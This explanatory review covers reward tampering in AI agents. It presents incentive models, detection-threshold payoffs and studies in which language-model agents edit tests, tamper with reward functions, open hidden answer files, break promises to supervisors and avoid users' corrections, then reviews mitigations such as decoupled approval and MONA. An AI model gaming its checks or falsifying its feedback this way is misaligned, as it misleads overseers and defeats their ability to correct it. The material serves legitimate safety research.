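For the other robot, the log affects the reward only through the robot's own later choices:

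decision → log → next route → arrival → reward

If the log can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the log is to make it more informative. For example, the robot might start recording delivery times to the minute. Everitt and colleagues apply this rule to an agent that tries to satisfy its user's real preferences and treats feedback only as evidence about them. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the feedback.

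This conclusion depends on the feedback affecting the world only through the agent's decisions. If a supervisor reads the delivery log and takes unreliable robots off the road, even the robot rewarded for real arrivals might gain by deleting an entry, because it can't deliver anything from the garage. Wanting better information can also lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

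An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. Correlations alone are also not enough to draw the arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities whatever the agent does, but only one correctly shows what the agent could gain by controlling.

### What an agent can tamper with

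In many systems, a program called the reward function calculates the reward from information about the world, and people's feedback trains or updates that program. An agent could tamper with the program, the information or the feedback. Everitt and colleagues give the following examples, which are all hypothetical, although the bug in Super Mario is real.

| What the agent alters | Example |
|---|---|
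| The reward function | An agent playing Super Mario uses a bug to run its own code and set the score |
| The feedback that trains the function | An agent that receives updates from its manufacturer designs one that always gives it the maximum reward |
| The function's inputs | A self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination |

For a coding agent, the equivalents would be rewriting the program that grades its work, influencing the examples that train the grader, and giving the grader a false test log.

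Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on special squares that switch the reward for each type of object between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. It has tampered with the function and avoided the feedback that would have corrected it.

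### The chance of detection

Tampering can carry a penalty. Suppose honest work on a coding task earns an average recorded score of 0.7. Altering the score earns 1 if nobody detects it and −1 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, tampering earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

This is more than 0.7 when p is below 15%. In general, if honest work earns H, undetected tampering earns V and detected tampering costs L, tampering pays when

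p < (V − H) / (V + L)

| Honest score | Score if caught | Tampering pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.7 | −1 | 15% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.7 | −5 | 5% |

An agent therefore has the most to gain from tampering on tasks it does badly. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) compares similar payoffs for an agent that submits its reasoning to an auditor, and counts the effort of preparing each report. These payoffs imply that a lower chance of detection is enough to deter lying when a convincing false report takes more work than an honest one.

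Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result for the extreme case with no detection at all. They assume that one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, that it is always available, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to reward one step later. Tampering at every step earns

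1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly once and tampers from then on earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). That is 1 − r less than it would earn by tampering from the start, or 0.3 if honest work earns 0.7. The agent loses this much each time it works honestly, regardless of how much it values the future.

They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to test whether grading their own work or being rewarded for the grade inflates the grades. In one condition, the models graded themselves but were rewarded according to an outside measure. In another, which used the same prompts, the grade was the reward. When the models summarised news articles, their grades exceeded their true scores by about 0.55 in the first condition and 0.92 in the second, so they were already overconfident and rewarding the grade made this much worse. When Llama's grade was its reward,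 its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. A version that did not grade itself and was rewarded according to the outside measure had a true score of about 0.20.

Tampering did not always replace the task. Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades.

### When an agent needs the record it would falsify

If an agent learns from the same record that determines its reward, falsifying the record also costs it information. Suppose this would raise the agent's recorded success rate to 1 but lower its true success rate from 0.7 to 0.5, because it could no longer learn from its mistakes. If a share w of its reward depends on the record and the rest on true success, falsifying the record pays when

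w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5 > 0.7

so when w is more than 0.4. With w = 0, the agent gains by keeping the record accurate. With w = 1, the lost information doesn't matter, because the agent no longer needs to succeed to get a perfect score.

If the agent keeps an accurate private copy, its true success rate stays at 0.7, and it gains from falsifying the official record whenever w is above zero. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their diagrams. An agent that shares observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, but it loses that reason when each has its own observations.

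Even with shared observations, the protection lasts only as long as the agent needs the information. In another of their grids, the agent earns reward for the diamonds that its camera shows in the goal area. It can attach pictures of diamonds to the lens, and they stay in view as it moves. The best policy for this reward is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal. The agent can then no longer see properly, but it needs no other visual information to earn the reward.

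A language-model agent often has a private record of its edits, even if nobody planned for one. If it edits a test log, its context still contains the command that made the edit, so for the rest of the session it has the information to work out what really happened. A later session that reads only the log lacks that information, so the false entry can mislead it.

### Reward as an input

An agent that reads a record of its rewards can learn from it that tampering works. Most reinforcement learning uses reward only to adjust a system's weights during training. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) also gives the reward to the system as an input. The system is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, it receives its last action, the reward for that action, the new situation and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. It keeps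 its internal state over several attempts at the same task and resets it for a new task. Training maximises the total reward over all the attempts at a task, not the reward for each attempt separately.

This produces learning at two speeds, which the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls slow and fast. Training changes the weights slowly, while the internal state adapts within a single task. Duan and colleagues tested the trained network on simulated slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With five machines and ten pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index won 464.

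The network could not alter its rewards, but the same kind of learning would help an agent that could. Suppose again that honest work earns 0.7 per attempt. Editing the score earns 1 if the score file is unprotected, which is the case for 20% of tasks, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a single attempt should not try the edit, because it earns only 0.2 on average. An agent with N attempts at the same task can try it once, read the resulting score, and continue only if it worked. It earns on average

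0.2 × N + 0.8 × 0.7 × (N − 1)

which is more than the honest total of 0.7 × N once there are at least ten attempts. An agent with no feedback on its edit would lose by trying it, however many attempts it had.

An altered entry can also keep paying after the step in which the agent alters it. Suppose one edit to a test file gives a score of 1 on all of the next ten attempts, and someone inspects the file only once, before the first of them. If the inspector finds the edit, the agent scores −1 on that attempt and works honestly on the other nine. Tampering then pays when

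10 × (1 − p) + p × (−1 + 9 × 0.7) > 7

A system gains by changing its error signal if the chance of detection is below about 64%, compared with 15% for an edit that affects a single score. If detection also ended the run, the 64% threshold would fall to 27%.

### Changing the world instead of the record

A system can also reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict, which leaves every entry in its record accurate. In the 75% forecast example, raising the forecast made the event more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news site's recommendation system whose goal is to predict what users will click. It can learn users' tastes, or it can change those tastes and drive away the users who are hardest to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes.

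An incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method would find the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for hidden incentives. In one, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round, so the system can reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

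The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round counts and the agent should defect.

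Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for later gains, although their loss and reward formulas had not changed. Because the outer process selected learners by their results, it favored those that had improved their own future.

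Some learners failed even when replacement happened after every round, so looking further ahead was not the only cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with high current scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in the same way without any outer process. With a discount factor of zero, it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

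Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive through context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner occupies that copy next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and replacement after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

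On a simulated news site, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in users' interests. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows how a training method can amplify this effect but not how large the effect is on real sites.

Companies can create a similar outer process without population-based training. If a company runs many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best error record, it favours versions that improve the record by any means, even if no version looks beyond its current task.

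### Does training on reward produce a system that seeks it?

The diagrams show what an agent could gain, but a trained agent may not try to gain it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the system a goal. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but nothing in its training has made getting the button pressed its goal.

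Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without making them care about reward, just as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without making them care about genetic fitness. Training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner also argues that a robot that wants rubbish in bins has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

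As the essay acknowledges, this argument applies to methods that directly strengthen actions followed by reward, not to agents that explicitly predict future reward and plan to maximise it. The essay also leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so thoughts about them can occur early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen those thoughts if they lead to reward.

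*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) accepts that reward need not become the goal, but considers which motivations would survive training. A system might seek reward itself, seek reward to gain influence for some other long-term aim, or have a collection of narrower habits that together earn high reward. All three could do equally well in training, so high reward does not show which one a system has. What the model learned before reinforcement learning also matters, because training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

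The essay also points out that if an agent alters the reward stored in a log file, but training uses a separate copy, the edit does not reinforce the behaviour that led to it. The agent might still alter the log for some other reason, but training would not teach it to do so.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models act on what they believe earns reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed the tool to complete its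 task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the increase varied between tests. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The models did not alter any reward, so this is evidence of reward-seeking, not tampering. But it shows that Turner's conclusion does not hold for every model trained with reinforcement learning.

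Reward-seeking isn't necessary for cheating either. A blog post on the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped and can do so from habit, without reasoning about reward. Turner's argument therefore weakens the prediction that systems will pursue reward by any available means, but it does not rule out tampering that training has directly strengthened.

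### Tampering that doesn't pay

An agent can also tamper with its error signal when doing the task without tampering would earn it more. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simulated grid. A quick solution earned nearly 1 point. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs: to explore, to pick up an object and to open a door.

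Each need started at 0.5, and their combined strength was the sum of their squares, 0.75. The reward at each step was the fall in that strength. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to

strength at the start − strength at the end

so an agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however it relieves them. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy is to use this action once or twice and still reach the goal. In 200 sampled layouts, completing the task always allowed a higher total than the 0.75 available without completing it.

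The agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their choices stayed close to random, so they had not found a clever way to cheat. The easy reward had kept them from learning the task.

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stopped tampering once the penalty for each reset reached a threshold between 0.011 and 0.035, depending on how fast the needs grew. The agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, just below this range, and in every run with a penalty of 0.1. A calculated threshold, such as the 15% chance of detection, therefore applies to an agent that has found the best policy, and one that is still learning may need a stronger deterrent.

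### Why a fixed update rule has no such incentive

Exponential smoothing and adaptive conformal inference cannot gain from a false record, because they are fixed rules that do not compare possible actions by expected reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states the general principle that an agent can never gain by changing something with no causal path to its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. A fixed rule has no utility, so no causal path can lead to it.

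Its record can still be wrong. When the bakery sells out and its software records sales as demand, the prediction sets become too narrow. The formula gains nothing from this, and it would respond the same way if someone had falsified the sales figures, perhaps because the bakery manager's bonus depended on the recorded miss rate.

A fixed rule for choosing among options can also favour one that tampers with the error signal. In the logging-fault example, Hedge settled on the option with the false zeros. It would have done the same if that option were a program that had learned to write the zeros itself.

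## Experiments in which feedback on failure led to cheating

A language-model agent that reads about its failures may respond by cheating, whereas a fixed update rule responds to every error in the same way. Since 2024, researchers have observed cheating that ranges from flattering a user to editing the tests or the reward function. Task difficulty makes it hard to show that the record of failure caused the cheating, as it does with the effect of past errors on accuracy. An agent that has failed many times has usually also had more chances to cheat.

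### Experiments from 2024

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can cause harm while pursuing a goal at test time, with no further training. In its example, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The engagement figures are accurate, so the agent is not tampering with its feedback. Pan and colleagues point out that tests on a fixed set of questions miss such behaviour, because they give the model no feedback on the effects of its outputs.

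Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. Some models went on to edit their own reward function, although no training task had rewarded this. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues built on this work in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), asking whether models would find such strategies without the training, just by reflecting on low scores.

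In one of the tasks, a user asks the model to confirm that every item on a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete, but some items the model was responsible for are not. The model scores 1 if it records the checklist as complete and −1 otherwise. After a low score, it reflects and tries again, as in Reflexion, with its earlier attempts, scores and reflections still in the context.

GPT-4o-mini gamed this task in 2% of 512 such sequences, but never in 10,240 single attempts. GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, the rate for these larger models was as high as 97%. Extra attempts cannot explain a rise of that size, because at 1.1% per attempt, a model would need more than 300 independent attempts for a 97% chance of gaming the task at least once.

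However, the sequences included both a record of failure and an instruction to think about how to improve, which could have encouraged gaming by itself. The tasks could be won only by gaming, so the feedback penalised every honest attempt. Not all the gaming was deliberate deception, because some models tried to complete the missing items themselves, although the prompt indicated that it was too late.

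Reflection alone never produced reward tampering. In the task that tested for it, the model had to say how many training episodes had taken place, but no file recorded the number. It could reach the required score only by editing a mock version of its reward function.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts at the other tasks and tested it without reflection. The model tampered with its reward function in two of the three training runs that used examples from sequences with reflection, though very rarely. It never did so when the examples came from single attempts, but two of those three runs stopped early because they produced too few successful examples, so those models had less training in gaming.

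### Ratings and test results as feedback

A record of success can also lead an agent to make bad decisions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models memories of past actions and the feedback each had received. Their 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models chose actions that had worked well in the past but harmed the interests of the user or the business. For example, when a person had been shot, a medical agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

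Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand, so the experiment shows what models do with a misleading record, but not how often an agent would create one itself. They report similar results with memories from simulated conversations, although that version was harder to run at scale.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied feedback from software tests. They changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

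On a set of software repair tasks, letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. But the agents got extra submissions as well as feedback. The extra submissions alone could explain the five-point increase if about one in thirteen of the agents that did not cheat at first did so on a later try.

Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating on these repairs from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that stops receives no further reports of failure, but the instructions also tell it that stopping is acceptable. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed to the reduction.

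In the coding experiments of *COBALT* (2026), models could revise only their own code, and some of the tests used for feedback were wrong. Even recent models changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests in many cases. Some of this may have been misplaced trust in the tests rather than deliberate cheating.

### Cheating that recurs from game to game

The lasting-memory experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* used Wordle, a game in which the player has a few tries to guess a five-letter word. The agent could look through a set of files, and opening the one that contained the answer counted as cheating. Each agent played ten games in a row and remembered all the earlier ones, and each model played 20 such sequences.

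Two of the five models never cheated in this setup. The other three, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often won and lost several games before they first cheated by opening the file. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

This pattern could arise even if earlier games had no effect on later ones. Suppose one model cheats in 80% of its games and another in 10%, regardless of earlier results. If they play the same number of games, the overall rate is 45%. But the rate in games that follow a cheat is 72%, because most of those games were played by the model that cheats more.

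Such selection can't explain repeated cheating across a single model's games. All of the model's sequences of games start in much the same way, and only the context carries information from one game to the next. If a model is more likely to cheat after it has cheated once, something in the context is probably responsible.

That something may just be knowledge of where to find the answer. In a separate test, the experimenters varied how well they hid the file. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated every time the prompt gave the file's location and never when they had to find it. Elsewhere, Gemini 3.1 Pro had used a decrypted file in one game and considered whether the same approach would work in the next.

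The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lasting memory can sustain cheating, but much weaker evidence that losing causes it. A better test would tell every agent where the file is and vary only whether the games it remembers were wins or losses. It would also forbid opening the file. The Wordle prompt didn't, so an agent might have opened it out of curiosity.

### Agents that log every score

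Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks and told them to log every experiment with its score. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices might appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up past results for each user instead of learning a pattern that would also work for new users.

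Two language models judged the runs and, on average, classified 57.1% as cheating. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks that had a real pattern to learn and so could be solved honestly. The logged scores could be accurate but still misleading, because the agents exploited the public test instead of falsifying its results.

All the agents were told to keep a log, so these rates don't show how logging affects cheating. Prasad and colleagues had compared runs with and without a log in a pilot on a different task. Two of the three runs without a log cheated, and none of the three with a log did. If logging had no effect and two of the six runs were going to cheat, there would be a one in five chance that both were in the group without a log.

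The main experiment tested a further step in which agents judged whether each experiment was valid as they logged it. Agents cheated in 56.3% of the 71 runs with this step and 55.6% of the 63 runs without it.

Comparing runs that happen to have log entries with runs that don't would be misleading, because an agent that barely starts a task has little opportunity to cheat. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 20.8% of all its runs, but in 46.8% of those with at least one logged experiment. More than half of its runs had no logged experiments.

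An agent with a longer record has also had more time to find a shortcut. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between measured and real improvement widened when coding agents had more steps. Having the agents review their own work reduced cheating only under a narrow range of settings on one set of tasks, and the benefit did not carry over to the other set.

### When cheating begins

If repeated failure leads to cheating, agents that cheat should tend to have longer runs of failure before they do so. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) checked this in Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, using impossible coding tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5.

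In 16 of 55 cases of cheating, the agent wrote code to fit the contradictory test before running any tests. The number of failures in a row did not distinguish the cheating runs from the others. In random pairs of one cheating run and one other run, the cheating run had the longer streak about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. A later set of runs gave 63%, but the uncertainty range included 50%.

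This exploratory analysis does not rule out an effect of failure. The other 39 cases of cheating came after at least one failed test run, so a first failure might matter even if later ones do not. The agents could also read the tests from the start, so an agent that noticed the contradiction did not need a failed test to learn that an honest solution would not pass.

Cheating started later in a study of longer tasks. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the first sign of cheating in 57 runs by agents that had not been told to cheat. They could identify it in 51 of them, typically 71% of the way through the run. The late start fits the idea that failures build up, but agents may also need time to find something to exploit. The researchers linked 27 of the starts to something the agent had observed, such as exposed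 test answers, and the other 24 to its recorded reasoning.

Some agents cheat even when nobody has told them that an earlier attempt failed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly. The agents saw the results of their commands, but they did not get a grade and a chance to retry. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

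Previous training may matter more than feedback during the task. DeepSeek-V3 had the same initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but cheated in only 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-V3's relied mainly on example answers. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

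### Tampering with tests and transcripts

Only some of this cheating involved changing the error signal itself. In *ImpossibleBench*, on software repairs with directly conflicting tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted mainly of editing the tests, despite instructions not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including redefining "equal" in the program so that a wrong answer counted as a match.

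Ghosh found no such tampering by the newer Claude models. In all 55 cases of cheating, the model wrote special code for the contradictory test and left no edited test behind. This doesn't show that newer models have stopped editing tests, because the tasks were short programming problems, not repairs to large pieces of software.

In another 40 runs, Sonnet 5.5 could edit the transcript of its own work, which a judge might later read. The model never edited it, but zero in 40 is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The tasks also gave the agent no special reason to edit the transcript, and a system whose reward depended on the transcript might behave differently.

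### Failed tests and a representation of desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April 2026, suggests one way failures might lead to cheating. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back to the model and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. These patterns influence what the model does, but they do not show whether it feels anything.

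In one coding task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than an ordinary program could. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed test and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that the numbers in every test list were evenly spaced, so it used a formula that works only for such lists. The pattern weakened after this solution passed.

To test whether the "desperate" pattern affected behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened it, a technique called steering. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate was about 5% when they weakened the pattern most and about 70% when they strengthened it most. Strengthening a "calm" pattern instead reduced cheating, from about 65% when they suppressed it to about 10% when they strengthened it.

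The steering experiments are good evidence that these patterns can change how often the model cheats. The link to failure is less certain, because the rise in the "desperate" pattern after failed tests comes from an example transcript, and strong steering may affect the model more than a few failed tests would. Researchers could test the link directly by preventing the pattern from rising as failures accumulate and measuring how much of any increase in cheating disappears.

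Describing high stakes in the prompt had much less effect in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Five models played Wordle and two puzzles under three prompts of increasing pressure. The first told them to win, the second promised rewards and punishments, and the third warned that another model would replace them if they lost. Cheating rates changed only slightly, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure.

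These results don't contradict Anthropic's. The models in the stress test played single games, so they had no earlier defeats in their context. A written threat may also affect a model differently from repeated failure, and nobody measured whether the threats strengthened the "desperate" pattern. The two studies used different models, and the stress test had only ten runs for each combination of model, game and prompt type.

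### The effect of task difficulty

Difficulty can also make an agent more likely to cheat before it has failed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and making the puzzles longer. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. These were single games, so a record of earlier defeats could not have caused the increase.

Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy.

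The amount of work needed to cheat may explain the difference. Opening the answer file in Wordle takes the same effort however few guesses the player has, but an agent repairing complicated software may have to understand much of the program before it can find a way around the tests. Researchers therefore cannot control for difficulty by assuming that harder tasks always lead to more cheating.

### The missing comparison

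No study has yet isolated the effect of the error record while holding task difficulty and the number of attempts fixed. Huang and colleagues came closest. They gave research agents either detailed feedback with a history of their attempts or only a rejection, and allowed the same number of rounds in both cases. However, they had told the agents to evade review.

Researchers could improve on this design by repeating the experiment that inserted either failed actions or neutral text into an agent's history, but with a task that the agent can complete either honestly or by cheating. They could give both groups the same information about the shortcut and the same number of attempts, so that only the record of failure differs.

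Such an experiment would need about 1,400 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the increase were the one Zhong and colleagues found, from 33% to 38%.

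## Ways to keep the error signal accurate

Clean restarts limit the harm that a record of mistakes does in an agent's context, and so does showing lessons only after a matching failure. But the agent can still gain by corrupting its feedback. Other designs remove or reduce this gain while still letting the system learn from feedback.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method in which an agent's policy picks two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other by how good it would be in the long run. Training uses the rating to adjust only how often the policy picks the rated action.

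Suppose an office assistant can either work or press a hidden button. Its supervisor rates working 1 and pressing the button 0, but each press adds 10 to whatever rating the system is recording at that moment. If the assistant gets ratings for its own actions, working gets 1 and pressing the button gets 10, so training favours the button. With decoupled approval, if the policy initially picks each action half the time, the four combinations of action taken and action rated are equally likely.

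| Action taken | Action rated | True rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Button | Button | 0 | 10 |

The recorded rating for work averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and the rating for the button averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Pressing the button raises both averages by the same amount, so work keeps its true one-point lead and training favours it.

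The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating. A button that added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing would defeat the method, because pressing the button would then average 5 and working would average 1. No method can learn under every kind of corruption, since an agent might always receive the same number whatever the supervisor thinks.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in simulated 3D rooms where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room stored the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving a block.

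| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback stored outside the room | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Replacing ordinary reward with approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling produced the rest. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The tampering detector had worked well on an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

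The main drawback is that the supervisor has to know which actions will turn out well. In these tests, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and few human supervisors would be as reliable. The method also doesn't teach an agent to avoid accidental tampering.

### Training each step on its own reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address cheating that takes several steps, such as tampering with a test now to score better later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

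immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on.

For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the program then earns 0.5 on thorough tests and 1 on easy ones. Under ordinary training, the total is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 0.9 either way, so training gives the agent no reason to make them easy.

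Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and it wrote programs that did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe applicants of some nationalities less favourably and to base its decisions on that tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions, and the agent scored about as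 well as it could without knowing nationality.

The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera's view with the other block. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, and the MONA agent did not.

Using MONA means giving up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They did not put a single figure on this loss. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

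MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. It also fails if the approval depends on what happens after the agent acts. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the model.

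Under MONA, the overseer must judge an action before seeing its results. The agent can still read the results of its earlier steps when it chooses the next one, but those results cannot be used to train the earlier steps. This protects the error signal, but training loses some of the information in an error record.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Some agents plan by predicting the outcome of each possible plan and scoring that outcome. If such an agent can alter its reward function, Everitt and colleagues recommend that it score every plan with its current function, not the one it would have after the change.

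In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function wrongly starts by giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Suppose the agent plans to change the reward for diamonds to +1 and then bring in two rocks and a diamond. The altered function would score the result 3, but the current function scores it 2 − 1 = 1. Bringing in only the rocks scores 2, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reward.

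If an agent's current function rewards gathering rocks but the user wants diamonds, the agent should let the user correct the function. Whether it does depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. An agent that expects a correction to change what it does later will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks, because collecting diamonds scores badly by its current function. An agent that plans as if its current function will guide all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent then gathers diamonds. However, this second agent also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidental changes.

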